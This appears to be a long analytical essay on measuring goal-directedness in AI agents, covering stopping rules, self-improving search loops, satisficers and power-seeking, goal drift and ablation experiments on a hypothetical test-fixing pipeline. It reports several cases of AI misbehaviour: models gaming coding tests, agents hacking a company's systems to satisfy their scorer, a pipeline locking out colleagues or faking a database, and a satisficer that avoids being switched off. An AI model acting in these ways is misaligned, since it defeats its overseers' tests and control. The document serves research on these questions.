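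*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) formally defines two stopping errors. Premature termination occurs when the last output doesn't meet the end requirements. A termination miss occurs when the agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after it has produced its final answer, which can go on indefinitely.

If another check would catch any remaining fault, an agent should stop when the chance that the task is unfinished, multiplied by the loss from stopping too soon, is less than the loss from running the check. If stopping too soon is 50 times as bad as running the check, the agent should stop when that chance falls below 2%. The rule requires a good estimate of that chance, which language models are poor at making. *CaRT* (2025) cites several studies in which they struggled to predict their own success even on simple questions, and proposes training them on how often they succeed when they stop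 at each point.

Another remedy is to let the model propose stopping but leave the decision to something else. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), the agent submits a certificate that points to recorded evidence, and an ordinary program with fixed rules checks it against the task's requirements. This works well when someone can state the requirements in advance. It helps less with research, which may have no agreed endpoint.

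### Three loops that look for something better

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop roughly as follows:

1. A person writes a function that scores any candidate program, and supplies a crude program to start from.
2. The system picks a stored program to improve, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores.
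3. A language model proposes edits.
4. The system runs the edited program and scores it. Programs that fail easy tests don't go on to harder ones.
5. The system stores promising programs and returns to step 2 until it has used up its computing budget.

On many mathematical problems, the programs are themselves search methods. Each has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. Methods that make big gains from a poor start tend to do best early in a run, while methods that fine-tune a good solution tend to do best later.

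Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One of its successes was in multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) has since given a 48-multiplication method that also works for ordinary numbers and needs only 204 other operations.

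The number of multiplications has a minimum, so this search has an end in principle, but nobody knows that minimum even for 3 × 3 matrices. A loop could reach it and keep searching, because its score doesn't measure how far it is from the minimum.

AlphaEvolve doesn't set its own goals. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems and usually needed no more than a few hours to set one up. They found that it sometimes struggled when the score didn't improve smoothly towards a solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that other experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. They revised what the score measured while the system was improving its score.

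*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to an AI agent's own code. The program started with one simple coding agent and kept its language model fixed, so only its tools and working procedures could change. In each round, the program picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The program then scored the copy on a set of software problems. It kept every copy that ran and could still edit code, including copies that scored lower than their parents.

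After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems, compared with 20% for the first. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. When they had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed. They leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

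Zhang and colleagues' agents could not change the archive's rules. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. In terms of Ashby's homeostat, this adds a third loop that changes how the second loop searches.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, which became popular in March 2026, is simpler. An agent edits one script that trains a small language model, runs it for about five minutes and checks the model's error on text it was not trained on. The agent keeps the change if the error has fallen and undoes it otherwise. Garry's List reports that in one session the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 of the changes. Critics told Fortune (2026) that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning that AI companies had used for years.

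| System | What varies | What it scores | What it keeps | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program | Whatever the user's function measures | Promising programs of various kinds | The computing budget |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Share of software problems solved | Every agent that can still edit code | 80 rounds |
| Autoresearch | A training script | Error after a short training run | Only improvements | A person |

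### Does never finishing make a system more goal-directed?

A system that never stops may seem more goal-directed than one that does, because it keeps looking for improvements and may find means that a system with a modest target would never need. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gave its agents better editing tools and a way to choose among several attempted solutions.

A system can run without end and still be only weakly goal-directed. A thermostat never finishes, yet it ranks low on most of the accounts considered so far because it has few means, no lookahead and no ability to change its rule. A chess program stops when the game ends, but it compares many lines of play before each move. A program that generated matrix methods at random forever and saved the best would pursue an open-ended goal with hardly any skill.

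Open-endedness is also easy to add or remove. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a research loop in which the agent was instructed to run until someone stopped it. When the agent stopped anyway, the software sent it "Continue". The researchers usually ended the loop after 50 to 200 rounds. Without the automatic message, the same agent would have searched in the same way but stopped sooner. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) uses very similar instructions but sets a maximum number of rounds, which makes the search finite without changing the agent.

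The stop rule should therefore be treated as a separate dimension, though it affects how to measure persistence. If a colleague breaks a test the night after the test-fixing pipeline has finished, the pipeline does nothing, whereas a thermostat would respond to an open window at any hour. This doesn't make the pipeline less persistent, because its goal was to get the tests to pass once. If the developer wanted them to keep passing, the pipeline would have to run again whenever one failed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an arrangement like this, in which an outer loop looks for new faults every night and starts a repair loop of at most 20 steps for each one. Like the thermostat, this arrangement maintains a state by reaching it repeatedly.

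A system that never stops also gains on MEG simply by making more decisions, as the thermostat did against the pipeline.

### Good enough, and being sure of it

Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer tries to reach a set score rather than keep improving it, which seems a safer aim for a powerful system.

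*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and wants an expected total of nine. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would never be satisfied. An agent that cared only about having ten would not make more, but it might count them obsessively, since each count would make it slightly surer.

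However, one easy way for the satisficer to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser can expect at least as many paperclips as a satisficer, so becoming one will meet the target if the target is reachable. The "at least nine" rule allows this because it sets a minimum for the result but doesn't limit the means.

When an agent stops also depends on how certain it needs to be. Suppose that one count in ten fails to notice a missing paperclip, and that the counts are independent. One count might satisfy an agent that wants to be 90% sure, but an agent that will accept only a one-in-a-million chance of missing a shortage needs six. Counting can't prevent theft or fire, though, so if the goal changed from getting ten paperclips to still having them next year, an agent that wanted to be nearly certain of success might try to control everyone who could reach them.

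*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that the problem extends beyond self-modification. In one of its examples, three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer chooses evenly among those worth at least 3. Suppose two of the outcomes require the agent to keep running, and the third is being switched off. In two of the six possible orders, both acceptable outcomes require it to keep running, so it always does. In the other four, it does so half the time. Averaged over all six orders, it keeps running two thirds of the time, as often as a maximiser would. Accepting less than the best outcome doesn't remove the tendency, because on average more of the acceptable outcomes still require the agent to keep running.

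One reply is that this satisficer chooses in an unusual way. Simon's satisficers look through the options one by one and take the first that is good enough, as the homeostat keeps the first setting that works, so their behaviour depends on the order of their search. An agent that considers ordinary plans first will rarely reach an extreme one. This reply is good for an agent with a modest target, but weaker if the target is so demanding that every ordinary plan fails.

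Another reply is to count the effort and resources used against the value of the outcome, so that building a maximiser would not be worthwhile. Critics point out that such an agent is itself a maximiser with a different utility function, so the dispute is partly about what "satisficer" means. Armstrong evidently thought the idea needed more work, since GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page lists two of his posts from March 2015, "Defining a limited satisficer" and "Creating a satisficer".

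A more practical reply is that today's agents don't choose plans by calculating expected utility, and that their budgets would cut off an endless search for certainty. A budget does limit how long an agent can keep checking, but not what it can do in that time. If the test-fixing pipeline ran a command on its third turn that locked every colleague out of the code so that nobody could break the tests again, a twenty-turn limit would not undo it.

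## Does treating an AI pipeline as an agent predict what it does?

A developer deciding how closely to watch the test-fixing pipeline can predict what it will do next in two ways. From the design stance, she follows its flow chart and predicts that the software will call the planner if a check fails. From the intentional stance, she starts from its goal and predicts that it will find another way to make the tests pass. Whether knowing the goal improves her prediction depends on how much of the pipeline's behavior the flow chart doesn't specify.

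### A fixed chain, a branching chain and a free planner

Suppose the first edit repairs ten of the twelve tests, and the other two fail with a message about a database setting. The developer might be running any of these pipelines:

- A fixed chain runs the tests, has a model write one edit, runs the tests again and emails a report.
- A branching chain has three responses to a failure. It returns a syntax error to the model, repeats a test run that timed out, and emails the developer about anything else.
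- A free planner passes the failure to a model, which can write any plan that its tools allow.

| Pipeline | Forecast from the flow chart | Forecast from the goal | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | It emails a report of two failures | It tries another fix | It emails the report |
| Branching chain | It emails the developer | It tries another fix | It emails the developer |
| Free planner | It calls the planner | It goes after the database setting | It probably goes after the database setting |

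Predicting from the goal gives the wrong forecast for the first two pipelines. It would have given the right one if the branching chain had met a time-out, since rerunning the tests might make them pass, but the flow chart already gave the exact step. In that case, the goal helps only a colleague who hasn't seen the flow chart, just as a guest can predict what a thermostat will do without knowing how it works.

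The free planner's flow chart gives a forecast that can't be wrong, because it fits every plan the model might write. Suppose the planner could do any of 20 things next, and four of them might repair the two tests. With only the flow chart, the developer has to give each action a probability of 1/20. If she assumes the planner is trying to repair the tests, she can give each of the four a probability of 1/4. If the planner then picks one of the four, her second forecast gave that action five times the probability that her first did, a gain of ln 5 = 1.6 in the units of the MEG score.

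In the branching chain, by contrast, the flow chart predicts the actual step with probability 1, so assuming a goal can't improve the prediction. MEG would still score this chain as goal-directed whenever its fixed response happened to be the useful one, with a score of up to ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for three responses, because MEG compares the goal's predictions with random guessing. A developer who has the flow chart needs to compare them with the flow chart's predictions instead.

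The distinction between the pipelines isn't absolute. Even the fixed chain contains a model that writes an edit, and knowing the goal helps the developer predict that the edit will concern the login code. The free planner has a budget, so the developer can tell from the flow chart that it will stop after twenty turns. The developer would expect it to keep trying if they knew only the goal.

Knowing an agent's goal can also help predict actions that nobody wanted. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks. The model broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had tested. METR also estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimate was about 11.3 hours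 if rule-breaking runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

OpenAI described the model as sometimes "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals". Someone who assumed that the model cared mainly about finishing the task could have foreseen this kind of behaviour, whereas a flow chart lists an agent's tools without showing which ones it will misuse. But they couldn't have predicted from the goal alone how often it would happen. In OpenAI's sample of real coding tasks from its own employees, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to about once in 400 tasks.

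### Ability that a model doesn't use

Anyone who forecasts from a goal also assumes that the system will use whatever ability it has. A pipeline that leaves two tests failing may not know how to repair them, or it may not have tried hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

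(actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's ability − random result).

A score of 1 means the model used all its relevant ability, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Even a weak model can therefore score 1.

In one task, the model was given three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For a 10-centimetre block, one reading is typically off by a centimetre, and the average of 16 readings by a quarter of a centimetre.

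Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure by having it estimate the height of a single block as its only task. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. For example, with blocks of 10, 8 and 6 centimetres, a random pair has an average combined height of 16 centimetres. If the simulated builder averages 17.6 and the model 17.2, the model scores (17.2 − 16)/(17.6 − 16) = 0.75.

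Another task was to arrange blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version the model had to build the towers itself, while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia. A combined task also withheld the blocks' heights. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task at each number of blocks.

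Most models did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that involved measuring, their shortfall was small enough to be chance. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Longer conversations did not explain the drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its estimated ability.

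The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of whether they would rebuild a collapsed tower. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable tendency in each model, so it could improve forecasts. A worker model in the pipeline might have the information that some tests fail only now and then, and might check thoroughly if checking were its whole job, but run the test only once when checking is one step in a repair. If the fault appears in one run out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time.

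These results have limits. All eight models date from April 2025 or earlier, and Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because they often invented the program's replies. The method also assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, but developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be serving that goal well.

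### Wrong about the map

The intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs as well as goals, so it should also predict mistakes, such as the man looking for his keys in the wrong place. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for such mistakes in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal activity researchers can inspect.

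The model could see the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from no inner walls to a full maze. Arghal and colleagues compared each move with the best available one. The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

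They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Someone who knew only the goal in the prompt would not have predicted this preference. But the preference only slightly reduced the model's success rate, which was 71.4% in runs with a key on one route and 75.5% in runs without one.

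To find out what the model "believed", Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to map the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The maps were about 70% accurate and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they often missed walls. The researchers then calculated the best moves on these maps. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on its map.

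Chance accounts for part of that figure. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the model closer to a given square, so up to about half of the wrong moves could look right even on a bad map. The share was 88% on grids with few walls and 37% in mazes, where usually one move in four is right. These figures are consistent with many failures coming from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a weak goal, though the evidence is much stronger for open grids than for mazes.

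It remains unclear whether the model uses the map. Altering its internal activity changed its moves only when done at all layers at once, not at single layers, so the evidence is weaker than in the Othello case.

Forecasting the pipeline's behavior from its beliefs means checking what its models have read. If a colleague moves the login function to another file during the run, the developer can predict that a worker with the old file in its conversation will edit the old copy. She couldn't predict this from the flow chart or the goal.

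Xu and Rivera (2024) had earlier tried to detect goal-directedness inside a model without naming a goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, they generated some policies at random and others by optimizing for random rewards in small simulated worlds, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. A policy's score is the classifier's odds that it came from a reward, so an 80% chance gives a score of 0.8/0.2 = 4. High-scoring policies tended to avoid staying in one place and to keep more states within reach.

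Xu and Rivera also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving feedback either on every word fragment or on only one or ten per text, to imitate rare rewards. A classifier that used the models' internal activity put versions trained on different problems in the right order. This shows that the classifier could detect how a model was trained, but not that any version had a goal, and it doesn't predict any of their actions.

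### Goals that drift

Predicting an agent's behaviour from its goal becomes less reliable if the goal changes during the run. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced a test in which a model manages a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the model either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and the available shares force it to choose between the two. Other messages then encourage it to pursue the opposite goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. When the whole budget is invested, the paper's drift score is the fraction of money in the wrong stocks, so a portfolio with 20% in the wrong stocks scores 0.2.

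Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then made the test harder in two ways. In one, GPT-4o-mini drifted for 30 steps, and then a model took over from it and read the record of its actions. In the other, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions.

| Model | After taking over from a drifting agent | After its goal changed |
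|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Took on the drift | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | Typically took on some drift | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Took on the drift | Kept the old goal |

This matters for pipelines because workers constantly continue from each other's records. A developer who expects a new worker to follow the prompt may be wrong if the previous worker strayed from it, and she would predict the new worker's behavior better by reading the record. The size of the effect depends on the setting, and it differed considerably in a second simulation, where models ranked patients in an emergency room.

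Some of the drift came from inaction. In another version, the models had to pursue low emissions first and then switch to profit. Several that continued from GPT-4o-mini's record put new money into profitable shares but kept their low-emission shares, so the profit goal predicted their purchases but not their failure to sell.

A pipeline adds another kind of drift, in which a model follows its own role at the expense of the system's goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes searchers that keep looking after they have found the key facts, and verifiers that reject results that already meet the goal. Such a verifier is easier to predict from its role of finding faults than from the purpose of the whole system.

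*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the goal disappears from what the model reads. For example, if a summary drops the instruction about the login tests, the pipeline may start tidying other code. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model has lost track of what it refers to, so it may confuse two login modules and keep working on the wrong one. The intentional stance can account for binding drift as a false belief, but after commitment drift there may no longer be a goal to base predictions on.

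### Failures that differ from run to run

A pipeline that drifts still has some goal that a patient observer might identify, but no single goal will predict the failures of a pipeline that fails in a different way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency by running models at least 30 times on most questions and dividing their errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes between runs. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance's share of the total error, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.

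Suppose a model's edits on a coding task pass a certain test in a fraction *p* of runs, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance's share of the error is *p*. A test that passes in nine runs out of ten therefore scores 0.9, and on any single test the score rises automatically as the model improves.

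Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and repairs to real software. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. When they split the runs on each software task at the median number of actions, the longer runs failed less consistently than the shorter ones. Variance's share of error rises automatically with success, but that can't explain the difference either, because the two groups scored about equally well.

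Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but slightly less consistently on the hardest ones.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the "Hot Mess" paper uses a poor measure of coherence, since a model that almost never errs could count as very incoherent, and a rock as very coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because they had measured only whether errors are consistent across separate runs. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments do not settle whether the paper's conclusion is true.

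The result about length still counts against using the stance to predict particular failures, since the developer can't expect to know which two tests a long run will leave broken. But inconsistent failures are compatible with a steady goal. The man looking for his keys might start in the kitchen one day and the bedroom the next, and an observer could still predict that he will keep searching.

Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers reduces variance, though averaging is rarely possible once an agent has acted in the world. They expect other kinds of error correction to reduce it too. If so, a pipeline that checks its work and replans should have more predictable results than the model inside it, even if its steps are harder to predict.

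### Isn't the goal already in the prompt?

A sceptic could say that ascribing goals to a pipeline is pointless, because the developer typed the goal in herself. Someone who reads the instruction "make all the tests of the login code pass" and concludes that the pipeline wants the tests to pass has learned nothing.

The prompt does name the goal, but the same sentence could appear in the prompts of the fixed chain, the branching chain and the free planner. Only the free planner would look for another way to reach the goal after an unexpected failure. Saying that a system has the goal implies that it will try other means when the first ones fail, which the prompt can't guarantee.

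The claim can also conflict with the prompt. After Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt, anyone reading it would have expected Qwen3-235B to buy low-emission shares, but the model kept pursuing profit. The useless key is a milder case because the task gave the model no reason to collect it.

People who agree that a system is pursuing a goal may still disagree about which goal. When a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI at first reported, according to The Decoder, that they did it to steal the solutions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) summarises a later METR investigation, which found that the agents' attack was part of learning how to satisfy the system that scored them. Someone who accepted the first account might expect the attacks to stop once the solutions were locked away, while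 someone who accepted the second would expect the agents to keep probing the scoring system.

The sceptic has a better argument when people choose the goal after seeing what the pipeline did, because they can always find a goal that fits even odd behaviour, as Dennett did for his lectern. The developer can guard against this by writing down her forecasts before a run. She might predict that if the models can't reach the database, they will replace it with a stand-in that always gives the expected answer. If the pipeline instead reports that the database is unavailable, she was wrong about how far it would go to make the tests pass.

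## One replanning pipeline put to every test

So far the developer has only predicted what the test-fixing pipeline will do. She can learn more by interfering with it, as Ashby did with the homeostat. She could copy the login code, with its twelve failing tests, to a spare machine where a bad run can't hurt anyone, and change one thing at a time. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively, but they recommend roughly this kind of experiment. In a realistic simulation, researchers can watch for persistence or responses to a change without assuming that the system has intentions. The results apply to real work only as far as the simulation resembles it.

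The pipeline is invented, so the verdicts on it are arguments, but researchers have run some similar tests on real systems.

### Disturbances, blocked routes and different starting points

To test persistence, suppose that each cycle of planning, editing and checking repairs three tests, and that the budget covers ten cycles. Before each cycle, a colleague breaks more of the login tests. If he breaks one each time, the number of failing tests falls by two per cycle, and the pipeline finishes after six cycles. If he breaks two, the pipeline needs twelve cycles, so it runs out of budget with two tests still failing. If he breaks three, it never finishes, whatever its budget. The thermostat had a similar limit when the outside temperature was −6 degrees.

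To test plasticity, the developer removes the workers' file-editing tool. The workers can still change a file by running a command, or restore an older version from the project's history. When Fourney and colleagues removed Magentic-One's workers one at a time, the system found similar substitutes, though not always good ones.

A high count of substitutes isn't always good. If the developer removed the tool because she wanted the code left alone, the pipeline with the most plasticity would be the most likely to go against her wishes. She should run the test twice, once with the tool missing and once with a message forbidding any change to the files. A pipeline that finds another route in the first case and stops in the second has both the plasticity and the restraint she needs.

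To test equifinality, she plants different faults in 40 copies of the code and counts how many the pipeline repairs. A thermostat brings every room to about 20 degrees, but the pipeline's runs can end in different programs that all pass the same twelve tests. One of them could detect each test and return the expected answer, so she keeps back some tests that the pipeline has no access to. If 36 of the 40 programs pass the visible tests and 30 also pass the hidden ones, the pipeline reaches passing tests from 36 starting points and working login code from at most 30.

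### A misleading error message and a dangerous command

The planner tends to attribute all failures that share an error message to a single fault. The developer can make this assumption wrong by planting nine separate faults that produce the same message. The first plan repairs one of them, the check fails, and the orchestrator writes another plan. The failed check triggers a change, as crossing the 45-degree limit did in the homeostat.

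Only the plan changes, though, so the next run starts with the same misleading rule. If the plan counts as one of the pipeline's rules, the pipeline is ultrastable by Ashby's standard within a run, but not from one run to the next. In the translation of Bun, Sumner himself repaired the procedure when a loop went wrong. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edited their own procedures, so they fit Ashby's standard better.

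Dennett's tower sorts systems by where they try out their options. The developer can test the pipeline by adding a command whose description warns that it deletes the accounts the tests need. If the pipeline runs the command once, loses the accounts and avoids the command afterwards, it has learned as a Skinnerian creature does. If it never runs the command, it has rejected the option in advance, but only with the help of someone else's warning. A stricter test uses a second harmful command with no warning, whose effect the models could work out by reading its code. Avoiding that one would be good evidence that the pipeline tried out the option internally before acting.

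She can use the same runs to test the intentional stance. Before each disturbance, she writes down one forecast based on the flow chart and another based on the goal, then counts how often each is right. To look for a world model, she can offer the planner a choice between attempting one repair and restoring an old version of the code that passes a known number of tests. If it chooses the old version only when that version passes at least ten, its choices imply that it expects about nine or ten tests to pass after a repair.

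### Changing what a tool does

The causal test changes what the pipeline's actions do. The developer alters the editing tool so that it saves changes in a draft folder, and they reach the program only when someone runs a second command, "apply". She describes the change in the tool's instructions in half the runs and gives no notice in the other half, where the tool still reports "saved".

With the notice, a capable model will probably run "apply" after its edit. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to inform of such changes because one can use ordinary language, and the same is true of a pipeline of language models. Without the notice, the pipeline can learn of the change only from the check. The tests fail with exactly the same messages as before, and the orchestrator has to infer that the edit had no effect. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested rarely recovered from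 permanent hidden faults, so the pipeline will probably often fail this version, while a thermostat fails both.

The developer has to compare many runs, because a single changed plan could be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues assume in their proof that an agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good policies, so it never switches without a reason. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two identical runs can produce different plans. If the pipeline runs "apply" in one run out of 20 before the notice and in 18 out of 20 after it, the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

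She also needs to check that the pipeline adapts because of what its edits achieve. She can tell it that the tests now run on a copy of the program that no edit can change. If it keeps choosing edits to fit the error messages, it may be responding to the messages out of habit, regardless of what the edits accomplish.

A replanning pipeline can adapt to its supervisors as well as its tools. Kenton and colleagues analyse an agent whose actions a human can override, and find that its best policy generally depends on how the human overrides them. If the developer tells the pipeline that a reviewer rejects any edit longer than 50 lines, it may split a 200-line edit into four. This adaptation would count towards passing the causal test, even if the reviewer wanted to limit how much the code changed.

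Another difficulty is that, in one sense, nothing in the pipeline adapts. The models' weights and the program around them are frozen, so one could describe the whole pipeline as a single fixed rule that turns text into actions, with the notice about "apply" as just more input text. On that description, the theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues implies that the pipeline is not a non-trivial agent, because none of its parts has a policy that changes.

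The alternative is to treat each cycle of the pipeline like one trial of the mouse on ice. Within a cycle, the plan determines how the workers respond to what they find, so it is part of their policy. Between cycles, the orchestrator rewrites the plan. As with the homeostat, this description is better because even the mouse would fail the test under the first one. Frozen models can therefore form a system that adapts, because the text one model writes changes what another does next.

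### Taking parts away

If this is right, cutting the flow of text should change the verdicts. Engineers call such an experiment an ablation. The developer builds three altered versions of the pipeline:

- In one, a fixed list replaces the planner. The workers repair the function, then the date, and the tests run. If any fail, the list starts again.
- Another has a planner but no checker. The workers carry out the plan, and the pipeline reports that it has finished.
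- The last keeps no memory between cycles. The planner sees the present code and test results but no record of earlier plans, and the program undoes any edit that didn't help.

| What the developer does | Full pipeline | Fixed list | No checker | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks another login test during the run | Repairs it | Repairs it only if a listed step covers it | Never detects it | Repairs it |
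| Removes the editing tool | Finds another way | A worker may find another way | A worker may find another way | Has to find another way in every cycle |
| Plants a fault that the first plan misses | Writes another plan | Repeats the list | Reports success anyway | May write the same plan again |
| Changes the editing tool and gives notice | Adapts | A worker adapts | Adapts | Adapts |
| Changes the editing tool without notice | Sometimes adapts after a failed check | Repeats the list | Reports success anyway | Rarely adapts |

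Removing the checker does the most damage, because the pipeline becomes open-loop, like a boiler on a timer. It can still pass the causal test when the developer gives notice, because that version measures whether a system can use a description of its actions' effects. The version without notice also requires the system to detect those effects. The customer-support model that called "done" too early had a measurement available, but nothing independently checked its decision to stop.

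The fixed list removes most of the adaptivity between steps but leaves some within them, because the workers are still language models. The fixed-list pipeline is therefore less rigid than Herbert, whose steps were themselves fixed responses.

Memory matters more for some faults than for others. Suppose a fault has four equally likely causes and the planner tries to repair one per cycle. If it remembers which repairs failed, it always succeeds within four cycles, and after 2.5 on average. Without that memory, it succeeds within four cycles 68% of the time if its guesses vary at random. If it always writes the same plan when it reads the same text, it succeeds 25% of the time, however many cycles it gets. Leaving failed edits in the files would help, because the files would then serve as a memory, much as the state of the desk triggered Herbert's next move.

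Experiments support parts of this. Magentic-One did worse without its ledgers and plans, but Fourney and colleagues removed both together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing memory and how much from losing planning. Reflexion's written lessons helped greatly in household games but hardly at all in the simulated shop.

### Six systems compared

In the next table, E marks verdicts based on an experiment with the system or a closely related one, and A marks verdicts based on argument, calculation or the system's design. Herbert represents behaviour-based robots, LATS represents tree search, and most of the evidence about replanning pipelines comes from Magentic-One.

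| | Thermostat | Homeostat | Behaviour-based robot | ReAct loop | Tree-search agent | Replanning pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | High within the furnace's range (A) | High, even after reversed connections (E) | Good in an ordinary office (E) | Good after brief, visible faults, poor after hidden ones (E) | Good if it can return to earlier states (A) | Good until breakages outpace repairs (A) |
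| Plasticity | One means of heating (A) | Several workable settings (E) | Very little (A) | Some, but it may repeat failed actions (E) | Several options at each step (A) | Sometimes replaces missing workers (E) |
| Equifinality | Starts from 10 to 34 degrees (A) | Returns to the centre from many settings (E) | Finishes even if someone hands it the can (E) | 71% of household games (E) | 84% to 93% of short programming problems (E) | 38% of GAIA questions (E) |
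| What it can change about itself | Nothing (A) | Its settings (E) | Nothing (A) | Its notes (A) | Its search and lessons (A) | Its plan and ledger (A) |
| Where it tries options | Nowhere (A) | On itself (E) | Nowhere (A) | In the world, after a thought (A) | In the world, then it goes back (A) | In the world, after a plan (A) |
| Causal test | Fails without its makers (A) | Passes narrowly (E) | Fails without its makers (A) | Probably passes with notice (A) | Probably passes with notice (A) | Probably passes with notice, often fails without (A) |
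| Does the goal predict more than the design? | Hardly (A) | Yes, for where it settles (A) | Little, and it can mislead (A) | Usually (E) | Probably (A) | Usually, but goals can drift (E) |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they don't rank the systems. The table leaves out world models because all three AI designs would share any world model their language model contains. Experiments support six of the seven verdicts on the homeostat, a machine from the 1940s, but only three of the verdicts on replanning pipelines. Ashby tested the homeostat by reversing its connections and watching how it responded, and someone could run an equivalent test on a pipeline in an afternoon.

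### Whose goal is it?

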